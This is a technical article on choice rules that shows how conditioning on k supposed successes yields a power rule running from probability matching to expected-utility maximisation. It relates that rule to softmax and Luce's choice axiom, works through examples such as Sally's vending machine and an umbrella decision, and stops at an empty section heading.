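# Softmax choice between probability matching and utility maximisation: conditioning on repeated successes

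## Expected utility, probability matching and softmax choice

A choice rule turns an agent's estimates of how good its actions are into a probability of choosing each one. Maximising, the strictest rule, always chooses the best action. Probability matching chooses each action in proportion to how often it would succeed, so it sometimes chooses worse actions. Softmax rules also favour better actions without ruling out worse ones, and a single adjustable number sets how strongly they do so. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers use softmax rules to describe people, animals and machines that usually choose the best action.

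An agent can choose an action by supposing that it has already achieved its goal, inferring how likely it is to have taken each action, and choosing among the actions with those probabilities. If it supposes a single success and has no prior preference among actions, this produces probability matching. If it supposes that the same action succeeded in several independent trials, it favours the better actions more strongly. As the number of trials grows, the probability that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility approaches one.

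### Expected utility and maximising

The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it (worth 5 whatever the weather). Without it, the walker either gets wet (worth 0) or stays dry with free hands (worth 10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximiser always chooses an action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the umbrella on every such walk, and would do so even if the expected utilities were 5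 and 4.99.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes which action is best. However, the order of the outcomes alone does not determine the best action. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2 instead of 10, 5 and 0, the walker ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

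We can use this freedom to divide the original umbrella utilities by 10, so that they run from 0 to 1. The two actions then have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If an agent cares only about reaching some goal, with a utility of 1 for reaching it and 0 for failing, the expected utility of an action a is its success probability, q(a).

### Probability matching and Thompson sampling

Probability matching means choosing each action with a probability proportional to its success probability. If we treat the utilities 0.5 and 0.4 as success probabilities, a matcher takes the umbrella on 5/9 (56%) of its walks. Its average utility is about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the maximiser.

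In a prediction task, exactly one option is right on each trial, so the success probabilities add up to 1 and matching means choosing each option as often as it is right. Suppose a light comes on at the left in 70% of trials and at the right in the other 30%. A matcher guesses left 70% of the time and is correct in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, while someone who always guesses left is correct in 70%. People often match anyway, at least roughly. Outside prediction tasks, the success probabilities need not add up to 1, and matching means choosing each option in proportion to its success probability. A doctor who matched between two medicines with cure rates of 90% and 60% would prescribe the first to 60% of patients and the second to 40%.

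Machine learning researchers often use "probability matching" to mean a different rule, Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. The rule is usually applied to the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks among slot machines whose payoffs it has to learn. In practice, the agent draws one guess about the unknown payoffs from its beliefs, then takes the action that would be best if the guess were true. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains that the rule is called probability matching because the agent matches its choice probabilities to its current beliefs about which action is optimal. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) traces the rule to a 1933 paper by Thompson and notes that experimental psychologists use "probability matching" for matching to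 the probability of an outcome.

Thompson sampling and probability matching can give quite different choices. If a doctor knows that two medicines have cure rates of 90% and 60%, Thompson sampling selects the first every time, while matching selects it for 60% of patients. Now suppose an established medicine cures half of all patients, and a new one has a 30% chance of curing 90% of patients and a 70% chance of curing 10%. The new medicine's overall success probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Matching selects it 40% of the time (0.34 out of 0.84), and Thompson sampling selects it 30% of the time. A doctor maximising the present patient's chance of a cure never prescribes it.

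*Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) stresses that Thompson sampling randomises because the agent is ignorant. The randomness can fade as the agent learns, which makes Thompson sampling a good way to explore. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it can achieve optimal regret, the total reward an agent loses by not choosing the best action from the start. A matcher in the psychologists' sense keeps randomising even after it has nothing left to learn, and conditioning on a single success produces this behaviour.

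### Odds, Bayes' rule and rejection sampling

The odds of one action over another are the ratio of their probabilities. If an agent picks one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the odds are 9 to 1 for the first. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here about 2.2. They are zero when the two actions are equally likely and negative when the second is more likely.

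Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner revises the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying them by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each hypothesis. Suppose a drawer holds three fair coins and one two-headed coin. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. Before the toss, the odds that it was the two-headed coin were 1 to 3. Heads is twice as probable with that coin as with a fair one, so the odds become 2 to 3, a probability of 0.4. In log-odds, the reasoner adds the logarithm of the ratio instead of multiplying by the ratio.

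Rejection sampling gives the same answer by proposing cases and keeping only those that fit the evidence. In 800 repetitions of the draw and toss, about 200 will involve the two-headed coin, and all of those land heads. About 600 will involve a fair coin, and about 300 of those land heads. Discarding the tails leaves about 500 cases, of which about 200, or 40%, involve the two-headed coin.

In *Church* (2012), Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues write this procedure as a function a few lines long in their programming language for probabilistic models, also called Church. The function runs a model repeatedly until a result passes a test, then returns that result. They also warn that exact sampling of this kind is often intractable. If only one proposal in a million passes the test, the program needs a million attempts, on average, for each sample it keeps.

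### The softmax formula

Softmax over expected utility gives each action the probability

P(a) = p0(a) × exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ p0(b) × exp(β × EU(b)),

where exp(x) is the number e raised to the power x and the sum runs over all available actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The action prior, p0(a), is the probability of each action before the agent considers its consequences. It can stand for habit, or for how readily an action comes to mind. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the rule favours better actions.

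The formula is easier to read as log-odds. The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the prior log-odds plus β times the difference in their expected utilities. The results below apply this to the umbrella decision, with expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.4, for a walker with no habit either way and for one who habitually takes an umbrella one time in five.

| β | Chance of taking the umbrella, even prior | Chance of taking it, prior of 20% |
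|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 73% | 40% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 99.98% |

At β = 0, the utilities have no effect and the agent follows its prior. At a moderate β, the better action becomes more likely, but a strong prior for another action can still outweigh a small advantage in utility. At a very large β, the best action has nearly all the probability, however small its advantage, provided its prior is not zero. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability in proportion to their priors. Radboud University's *The Observation Equation*, a teaching page on modelling choices between two options, describes choices as more exploratory at a low β and more deterministic at a high β. A negative β would favour the worst option.

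A value of β means little without its utility scale. On the original umbrella scale of 0 to 10, the walker behaves at β = 1 exactly as it does at β = 10 in the table.

*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for decisions under a deadline. Each option has an initial bias, which corresponds to the action prior, and a noise term corresponds to 1/β and shrinks as the time to decide grows. Choices follow the initial bias when there is no time to decide, and only the best options are chosen when time is unlimited.

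### Where the formula came from

The oldest version of softmax is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, which Ludwig Boltzmann introduced in 1868. It gives each state of a system a probability proportional to exp(−energy / (kT)), where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the lowest-energy states. Replacing negative energy with utility gives softmax with an even prior, and β corresponds to 1/(kT), which is why it is called the "inverse temperature".

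The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about choice alone. He assumed that when two options are offered, each has some chance of being chosen. He also assumed the choice axiom. Under this axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a large menu equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller part of the menu containing that option, times the probability of choosing the option from that part alone. It follows that adding tea to a menu does not change the odds of choosing coffee over juice. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues restate Luce's theorem, the rules that satisfy both assumptions are exactly those that make choice probabilities proportional to exp(v(a)) for some score v.

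Luce's theorem does not specify the score v(a). Setting v(a) to β times expected utility gives softmax over expected utility with an even prior. Setting it to the logarithm of the success probability q(a) gives probability matching, because exp(ln q(a)) = q(a). Both rules therefore satisfy Luce's assumptions, as long as no action has a success probability of zero.

Economists came to the softmax formula through random-utility models. Daniel McFadden recalls in his autobiographical note, *Daniel L. McFadden*, that in 1964 he worked with a graduate student, Phoebe Cottingham, who had data on how California's transport department chose freeway routes. He built a statistical model on Luce's theory, then used work by Thurstone and Marschak to connect it to the economic theory of choice. In a random-utility model, the chooser adds a random error to the utility of each option and picks the option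 with the largest total. If the errors are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, the choice frequencies are exactly those of softmax. Larger errors correspond to a smaller β.

The errors can represent differences in taste instead of mistakes. McFadden explains choice probabilities this way in an article for Access Magazine, where each traveller pursues their own interest and the randomness comes from who happens to be travelling. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues instead describe a single person who misjudges the options under time pressure. Both explanations lead to the same formula, so a good fit to data does not show which one applies. The formula can still predict well. Before the Bay Area's BART rail system opened, McFadden's team forecast that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure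 in 1975 was 6.2%, although McFadden concedes that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport.

The rule now has several names. According to Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, it is known as logit choice in economics and as the softmax function in neuroscience and cognitive psychology, and it is the basis of "quantal response equilibrium" in game theory. AI researchers who model other agents often call behaviour that follows the rule "Boltzmann-rational", and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calls β a "rationality parameter".

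### "Soft-max optimal"

The online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* describes an agent that chooses by inference in terms of softmax. In the first edition's chapter *Inference about inference*, Sally wants a cookie from a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a cookie 10% of the time and button b 90% of the time; otherwise a bagel comes out. The program models Sally's choice by rejection sampling. It proposes a button at random, runs the machine, keeps the button if a cookie appears and tries again if not. Sally therefore presses b about 90% of the time. The chapter points out that this way of choosing is not optimal and calls it "soft-max optimal", or following the "Boltzmann policy".

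Goodman and colleagues had used similar wording for planning in Church. Following work by Toussaint and others from 2006, they convert rewards into the probability of one "ultimate reward", suppose that the agent received it, and infer the agent's first action. They write that the resulting decisions "softmaximize" expected reward. In their example game, a player tries to get past position 5 before play ends, and risks being sent back to the start if it moves on a red light. The simulated player moves on red less often as it nears the goal line, where it has more to lose, but they remark that its behaviour stays fairly random even in extreme positions.

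Sally is matching by the definitions above, because the success probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 and she chooses the buttons in the same proportions. Under softmax over expected utility with β = 1, she would press b only 69% of the time, and reaching 90% would require a β of about 2.75. A later example in the chapter has separate programs for "matching" and "softmax", both run on utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Matching picks the best option 33% of the time, and softmax with β = 1 picks it 64% of the time. Adding 10 to every utility would reduce the matching figure to 23% but not change the softmax figure, because matching depends on the ratios between utilities and softmax depends on the differences. "Soft-max optimal" is accurate for Sally if the score inside the exponential is the logarithm of the success probability and β = 1.

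## From one supposed success to many

### Running Sally's program

Sally's program keeps proposing buttons until one passes the test by producing a cookie. Button a passes with probability 0.1 and button b with probability 0.9. Suppose we let the program make 1,000 attempts with an even prior, without stopping at the first cookie. About 500 attempts use button a, and 50 of those produce a cookie. The other 500 use button b, and 450 of those produce a cookie. Of the 500 attempts that pass the test, 450 use b, so Sally presses b 90% of the time.

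Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a simulation. The probability of proposing action a and then succeeding with it is p0(a) × q(a). Dividing by the total for all the actions gives

P(a given success) = p0(a) × q(a) / Σ p0(a′) × q(a′),

where the sum runs over every available action a′. With an even prior, the p0 terms cancel and the choice probabilities are proportional to the success probabilities, which is probability matching.

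In the 2015 thesis *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, Stuhlmüller points out that probabilistic programs can represent conditioning inside a model, whereas earlier formalisms only applied it to a model from outside. Here, Sally chooses by conditioning within the model, and her choices are random only because the machine is. In a simpler version in *Inference about inference*, button b always gives a cookie and button a never does, so Sally always presses b. In another version, button b is broken and gives a cookie only half the time, while button a still gives one 10% of the time. If Sally wants a cookie, she presses b on 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 83% of occasions.

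This is a softmax over the logarithm of the success probability, with β = 1, rather than over expected utility. If the machine jams half the time whichever button Sally presses, the success probabilities drop to 0.05 and 0.45, but their ratio is still 9, so she still presses b 90% of the time. A softmax over expected utility with β = 2.75 would have given 90% before the jamming but would now give 75%, because the difference in expected utility between the two buttons has halved.

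Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, argue that it is irrational to condition a choice on the hoped-for event. They attribute the practice to Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014), in *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, among others. In their example, Alice wants to meet Bob but can't reach him by phone. There are two bars, and each of them normally goes to the first one 55% of the time. If Alice supposes that they met and infers where she went, she chooses the first bar with probability 0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²), or about 60%. They object that if Alice knows Bob favours the first bar even slightly, she should always go there. The objection also applies to Sally, who gets a cookie on 82% of her visits but would get one on 90% if she always pressed b.

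### Supposing several successes

We can make Sally more reliable by making the test harder to pass. The program now proposes a button, runs the machine k times with that same button, and keeps the button only if every run produces a cookie. (This k has nothing to do with the physical constant in the Boltzmann distribution.) If each run is a fresh draw, the probability that all k succeed is q(a) multiplied by itself k times. Bayes' rule then gives the power rule:

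P(a given k successes) = p0(a) × q(a)^k / Σ p0(a′) × q(a′)^k.

With k = 2 and 1,000 attempts, about 5 of the 500 proposals of button a and about 405 of the 500 proposals of button b produce two cookies. Sally therefore presses b in 405 out of 410 cases, or 98.8%.

The program has to use the same button for every run in an attempt. If it proposed a new button for each run and required every run to succeed, each button would still be b only 90% of the time, however many runs there were.

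The vending machine programs in *Inference about inference* require only one success per choice, but the chapter uses the same statistical principle in a factory example. A machine makes widgets of various sizes, and a tester passes only those above an unknown threshold, which we infer from seeing widgets of sizes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 pass. With the chapter's numbers, the probability that the threshold is 0.5 is 73% after the first widget and 91% after all three. Each widget adds evidence because the threshold is the same for all of them. In the power rule, the action corresponds to the threshold and the supposed successes to the widgets.

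The table shows how often the agent chooses the better of two actions with equal priors.

| Required successes, k | 0.9 against 0.1 | 0.6 against 0.4 | 0.505 against 0.495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 77.1% | 51.5% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 88.4% | 52.5% |
| 10 | over 99.999% | 98.3% | 55.0% |

In log-odds, the rule is a straight line:

log-odds of action 1 over action 2 = prior log-odds + k × ln(q1/q2).

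Each additional supposed success adds the same amount to the log odds of choosing the better option, about 2.2 for Sally's buttons and 0.41 for success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. So k, the number of supposed successes, is the inverse temperature of a softmax over ln q, where q is an option's success probability.

The action prior enters the formula only once, so a habit matters less as k grows. Another machine in the chapter has a single button that Sally can press several times, with a prior of 70% for one press and 21% for two. Suppose one press gives a cookie 20% of the time and two presses give one 90% of the time. The odds of two presses over one are 0.3 before Sally considers the consequences, 1.35 after one supposed success and 6.1 after two.

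Alice's choice also becomes more deterministic. Her prior for the first bar and her chance of meeting Bob there are both 0.55, so she goes there 60% of the time at k = 1 and 90% at k = 10. As k grows further, her behaviour approaches the rule that Tolpin and Dobkin say she should follow.

Figures like those in the table can also come from two people reasoning about each other. Kjellerstrand's *Schelling coordination game in Picat* simulates a game in which each player chooses a good bar 60% of the time by default. One player infers where to go by supposing that they meet the other, who has inferred where to go in the same way. The good bar's share rose to 77.5% at a reasoning depth of 1 and 88.5% at a depth of 2. These are close to the power rule's 77.1% at k = 3 and 88.4% at k = 5, because each nested inference multiplies the odds by another 1.5. Nobody in the game supposes that a single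 action succeeded several times, but we could not tell this from the simulated choices alone.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose two actions have equal priors, action 1 has the higher success probability, and we want the agent to choose it with probability at least 1 − δ. The odds in its favour, (q1/q2)^k, must then be at least (1 − δ)/δ. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(q1/q2).

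For 95% reliability, the top of the fraction is ln 19, or about 2.94. Rounding up, the agent needs 2 successes when the success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, 8 when they are 0.6 and 0.4, and 148 when they are 0.505 and 0.495. For 99% reliability, it needs 3, 12 and 230. The required k therefore grows fairly slowly with reliability, but becomes large when the actions are nearly equal. When two success probabilities are close, halving the gap between them roughly doubles k.

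Only the ratio of the success probabilities matters. An agent choosing between actions that succeed 0.2% and 0.1% of the time needs 5 successes for 95% reliability, the same as for 80% and 40%. But a program that finds the answer by rejection sampling would take vastly longer in the first case.

An unfavourable prior adds the logarithm of the prior odds against action 1 to the numerator. For the walker who habitually carries an umbrella one time in five, the expected utilities, treated as success probabilities, are 0.5 with the umbrella and 0.4 without it. The walker needs 20 successes to take the umbrella 95% of the time, compared with 14 with an even prior.

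The agent could also always take the most probable action instead of choosing at random according to the probabilities. With an even prior, that makes it a maximiser at k = 1, because the action with the highest success probability is already the most probable. The habitual walker would still leave the umbrella at home until k reached 7, when the evidence would outweigh the habit.

### The limit as k grows

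With a finite number of actions, the power rule approaches maximising as k grows. To prove this, let q* be the highest success probability among the actions whose prior is above zero, and assume that q* is itself above zero. Dividing the top and bottom of the power rule by q* to the power k gives

P(a given k successes) = p0(a) × (q(a)/q*)^k / Σ p0(a′) × (q(a′)/q*)^k.

The ratio q(a)/q* is less than 1 for any action worse than the best, so its kth power shrinks towards zero as k grows. For a best action, the ratio is exactly 1 and the action's term stays at p0(a). The probability of every inferior action therefore goes to zero.

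As k grows, the probability of a single best action goes to 1. If several actions tie for best, each ends up with its prior divided by the total prior of the tied actions. For example, two tied actions with priors of 30% and 10% end up with 75% and 25%, and increasing k further doesn't change that split.

An action with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero at every k, even if it would always succeed, because the program never proposes it. In the limit, the agent therefore maximises only over actions with a nonzero prior. If all of those actions have a success probability of zero, the power rule divides zero by zero and Sally's program runs forever.

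At any finite k, every action with a non-zero prior and some chance of success keeps some probability. Actions that cannot succeed already have zero probability at k = 1, whereas a softmax over expected utility would still choose them occasionally.

With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. If every extra press of the single-button machine slightly raised the chance of a cookie, Sally would become more and more likely to choose longer sequences as k grew. Her overall chance of getting a cookie would still approach the limit of the chances those sequences give as they get longer.

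### Why average success never falls

Even before the limit, requiring more successes never reduces the agent's overall chance of success. Write P_k(a) for the probability of action a under the power rule, and S(k) for the average success probability, Σ P_k(a) × q(a). Differentiating the power rule with respect to k gives

dP_k(a)/dk = P_k(a) × (ln q(a) − L),

where L is the average of ln q under the current choice probabilities. An action gains probability when its log success probability is above that average and loses probability when it is below. Multiplying by q(a) and adding up over the actions gives

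dS/dk = Σ P_k(a) × q(a) × ln q(a) − S(k) × L.

This is the covariance of q and ln q. It cannot be negative, because the logarithm rises whenever its argument rises. To see this, draw two actions independently from P_k. The covariance is half the average of (q − q′) × (ln q − ln q′), where q and q′ are their success probabilities, and the two brackets always have the same sign. It is zero only if all the actions still in play are equally good. (Actions that never succeed have no finite logarithm, but they drop out as soon as k is above zero, and removing them can only raise the average.)

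Sally gets a cookie 50% of the time if she presses buttons at random, 82% if she conditions on one supposed success (k = 1), 89.0% at k = 2 and 89.9% at k = 3. If the buttons' success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, her success rate is 52% at k = 1, 57.7% at k = 5 and 59.7% at k = 10.

The result concerns the average, so a middling action can gain probability before losing it, though the best action's probability never falls. Given three actions with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and equal priors, the middle one has a probability of 33% at k = 0, 37.5% at k = 1 and 30.5% at k = 2.

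A low probability of choosing the best action is not always costly. An agent needs 148 successes to choose reliably between 0.505 and 0.495, but even at k = 1 its average success is within half a percentage point of the best available. For two actions with an even prior, the shortfall is

(q1 − q2) / (1 + (q1/q2)^k).

If x = k × ln(q1/q2), the gap q1 − q2 is at most x/k, so the shortfall is at most x/(1 + exp(x)), divided by k. Since x/(1 + exp(x)) never exceeds about 0.28, the agent loses less than three percentage points with ten required successes, whatever the two success probabilities are. An uneven prior can make the loss larger.

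All of this assumes that the agent wants to succeed as often as possible. Tolpin and Dobkin think that people often choose at random for other reasons. In their example, Bob has scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and they suggest that he would be less happy eating eggs every day. These percentages describe the mixture Bob wants, so a larger k makes the model worse. If we treated them as success probabilities, the power rule with k = 5 would predict eggs on 88% of mornings.

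They also complain that Alice's liking for the first bar is expressed as a probability, while her wish to meet Bob is an absolute condition. The power rule does not remove this mismatch. If the action prior represents a habit, it makes sense for it to matter less as the agent optimises harder. If it represents how much Alice enjoys each bar, raising k makes her care less about the bar and more about meeting Bob, although her tastes have not changed. One remedy is to count her enjoyment of the bar as part of success and use the prior only for habits.

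### Zero, fractional and random numbers of successes

At k = 0 the program has nothing to test. It accepts the first action it proposes, and the agent follows its prior.

The formula also works for values of k between whole numbers, although k is then no longer a count of trials. At k = 0.5, Sally's odds of pressing b are √9 to 1, or 3 to 1, so she presses it 75% of the time. A value below 1 describes an agent that responds to differences in success less strongly than a matcher does.

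A fractional k is not the same as supposing that the action succeeds some fraction of the time. Tolpin and Dobkin use a method called stochastic conditioning, which conditions on a whole distribution of observations by raising the probability of each observation to the power of its frequency. If the supposed outcomes are successes with frequency s and failures with frequency 1 − s, an action's weight is

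p0(a) × q(a)^s × (1 − q(a))^(1 − s).

With an even prior, this weight is largest when q(a) equals s. An agent that supposed a 90% success rate would therefore prefer a button that works 90% of the time to one that works 99% of the time, with weights of about 0.72 and 0.63. With a fractional k, there is no failure term, so the agent never prefers the less successful button.

We can also let the number of required successes vary at random, and one way of doing this gives exactly the softmax over expected utility. For each proposed action, the program draws a number of trials from a Poisson distribution with mean β, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. It keeps the action if none of the trials fails. The number of failures then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean β × (1 − q(a)), so the probability of no failures is

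exp(−β × (1 − q(a))) = exp(−β) × exp(β × q(a)).

The factor exp(−β) cancels because it is the same for every action, so the choice probabilities are proportional to p0(a) × exp(β × q(a)). With β = 1, Sally presses b 69% of the time, compared with 90% when exactly one success was required, because the program draws zero trials for 37% of proposals and accepts those without a test. The program has to draw a new number of trials for each proposal. If it drew one number at the start and kept proposing buttons until one passed, Sally would press b 78% of the time.

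This construction helps with a practical problem. Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, remark that translating softmax over expected utility directly into a sampling-based language seems to require extra programming constructs that represent whole distributions. A program in *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* uses such constructs to calculate the expected utility of an Italian and a French restaurant, then weights the choice between them accordingly. The Poisson version checks only whether the sampled trials succeeded, without calculating an expected utility.

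The restaurant example also shows how different the scales of k and β can be. A bad meal is worth −10, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant has probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for these outcomes, and the French one has 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Their expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3, so with β = 1 the agent chooses French 89% of the time. If the utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the expected utilities become 0.73 and 0.85. The agent would then choose French only 54% of the time with one required success (k = 1), and reaching 89% would take about 14. The Poisson version reaches 89% with a mean of 18 trials, because the original utility scale was 18 units wide.

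For two actions, some β always reproduces the effect of a given k, but for three or more, usually no single β does. If the success probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, matching the odds between the first two actions at k = 1 requires a β of about 4.0, while matching those between the last two requires about 1.5. The values differ because the power rule responds more strongly to a given difference in success probability when success is rare.

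### Larger menus and duplicate options

Sally's 90% also depends on how many bad buttons the machine has. Suppose it has ten buttons, one that gives a cookie 90% of the time and nine that each do so 10% of the time. With an even prior and one supposed success, the good button and the nine bad ones combined each have a weight of 0.9, so Sally presses the good button only 50% of the time. With two successes, the good button has a weight of 0.81 and the bad ones have a combined weight of 0.09, so she presses the good button 90% of the time. With three, she presses it 98.8% of the time.

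The odds of the good button over any one bad button are still 9 to 1 at k = 1, as Luce's choice axiom requires. Each action has a separate weight, p0(a) × q(a)^k, so adding an action lowers the probability of every existing action by the same proportion.

Extra successes can offset a larger number of bad actions. If there are m equally bad actions instead of one, the agent needs ln m / ln(q1/q2) more successes to choose the good action as often as before. For Sally's machine this is ln 9 / ln 9, or one. With success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, nine bad actions would require 5.4 more successes than one bad action would, which rounds up to 6 because successes come in whole numbers.

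The standard objection to Luce's axiom concerns duplicate options. Suppose a commuter can drive or take a red bus, and either gets them to work on time on 80% of days. With an even prior, they drive half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. If all three options have equal priors, the commuter drives only a third of the time, although nothing about driving or taking the bus has changed. We would expect them to drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

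Requiring more successes does not help here, because all three options are equally good and the power rule gives equally good options the same probability for every k. It does help when the car is better than the buses. If the car is punctual 90% of the time and each bus 80%, adding the blue bus lowers the probability of choosing the car from 53% to 36% at k = 1, from 76% to 62% at k = 10, and from 99.7% to 99.4% at k = 50.

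Changing the action prior removes the problem at every k. If the car has a prior of 1/2 and each bus has 1/4, the two buses together have the same weight as the original red bus, whatever their success probability. But the commuter's odds of driving over taking the red bus are then 2 to 1 when the blue bus runs and 1 to 1 when it does not, which violates Luce's axiom. Choosing k doesn't determine whether the two buses count as one action or two, so anyone using the power rule to model the commuter has to decide that separately.

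## What counts as a success, and why the trials must be independent

Anyone who uses the power rule also has to decide what counts as a success. Sally either gets a cookie or doesn't, but the outcomes of most choices are better or worse by degrees. Suppose someone can take $36 for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of $100 and nothing. Their utility for x dollars is √(x/100), so each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. The $36 has a utility of 0.6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so a maximiser takes the $36, even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

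### Turning utility into a yes-or-no success

The program can treat an outcome's utility as the probability that the outcome passes the test. We first rescale the utilities so that the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1:

u(o) = (U(o) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst)).

For each trial, the program draws an outcome o of the proposed action and accepts it with probability u(o). It always accepts $100, never accepts $0, and accepts $36 on 60% of trials. The probability that a trial of action a succeeds is then

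q(a) = Σ P(o given a) × u(o),

which is the action's expected utility on the new scale. The power rule therefore applies without any changes. The program never has to calculate the sum, because one sampled outcome and one weighted coin toss produce a success with the right probability. Dughmi, Hartline and colleagues (2017), in *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design*, use the same step to turn any random quantity between 0 and 1 into a coin toss.

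The psychologists Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, use this coding in a theory of how the brain plans. They explain that the agent needs a yes-or-no event to condition on because, if reward is an ordinary number, the agent has to suppose that it received some particular amount. It could suppose the largest possible amount, but often no available action can produce that amount, or none can produce it for certain. They also stress that the coded number represents the size of a reward, even when the agent is sure to receive it. In our example, coding the $36 as 0.6 does not mean that the money might fail to arrive.

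### Utility as the chance of beating a random target

The coin toss may look like an artificial device, but Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, give it a meaning. A utility function that rises with money from 0 to 1 has the same mathematical form as a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random number is at most x. We can therefore imagine a random target V, independent of the prize, that is at most x dollars with probability u(x). The expected utility of a gamble with prize X is then the probability that the prize meets the target:

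EU(X) = P(X ≥ V).

With the utility function √(x/100), half of all targets are below $25, and 60% are below $36. A prize of $36 therefore meets the target 60% of the time, $100 always meets it, and the gamble meets it half the time. Because low targets are common, the first few dollars raise the chance of meeting the target more than later dollars do, so the person is averse to risk.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest several interpretations of the target, such as what the person would get by walking away, or a minimum acceptable amount that the person doesn't know exactly. They admit that none fully convinces them. The equation holds whether or not anyone has a target in mind.

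In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) derive the same equivalence from Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. They show that we cannot tell whether someone who satisfies the axioms is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. They also point out that decision analysts already measure utilities as probabilities. To find the utility of $36, an analyst asks what chance of winning $100, with nothing otherwise, the person would find exactly as good, which here is 60%.

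The target and the prize have to be independent within each trial. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of investment returns, where the same return is worth less when inflation is high. Suppose an investor needs 3% when inflation is low and 6% when it is high, and the two are equally likely. One fund returns 5% when inflation is low and nothing when it is high, and another does the reverse. Both funds have the same expected utility if utility depends only on the return, but the first meets the target half the time and the second never does. To handle this case, the program has to draw inflation first, then the return and target for that level of inflation.

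*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that when outcomes have several attributes, such as pay and free time, some utility functions cannot be written as a probability of meeting targets. The weighted coin still works, since it needs only a number between 0 and 1 for each outcome.

### The zero and the unit of utility

Rescaling requires choosing which outcome has a utility of zero. This makes no difference to a maximiser, but it changes the choices that the power rule produces. In one of Solway and Botvinick's simulations, a rat can press one lever for a food worth 2 or another for a food worth 1. Their formula assigns zero to a punishment as large as the best reward, although neither lever can produce it, so the two foods get success probabilities of 1 and 0.75. If we instead assigned zero to getting no food, the rat's preferences would be the same,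 but the probabilities would be 1 and 0.5. With an even prior and one supposed success, the rat would choose the better food 57% of the time on the first scale and 67% on the second. After five supposed successes, the figures would be 81% and 97%.

The power rule depends on ratios, so it is sensitive to the zero of the utility scale but not to its unit. Softmax over expected utility depends on differences, so it is sensitive only to the unit. Both effects appear if we extend the money scale to include a loss that neither option can cause, with a utility of −1. When the extended scale is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the old range becomes its top half, so the $36 now has a utility of 0.8 and the gamble 0.75.

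| Choice rule | Chance of taking the $36, original scale | Chance, extended scale |
|---|---|---|
| Power rule, k = 10 | 86% | 66% |
| Softmax over expected utility, β = 10 | 73% | 62% |

Doubling β to 20 restores the softmax choice probabilities exactly, for any number of options. For the power rule, raising k to about 28 restores the probabilities for these two options, but with three or more options, usually no single k restores all the probabilities.

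A value of k is therefore meaningful only if the zero of the utility scale isn't arbitrary. If the agent has a goal that it either reaches or misses, failure is the natural zero. In the money example, the person's preferences don't determine whether zero should be winning nothing, losing $100 or losing everything they own, so a claim that they act "as if k = 10" depends partly on where we put zero.

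### Fresh draws and shared draws

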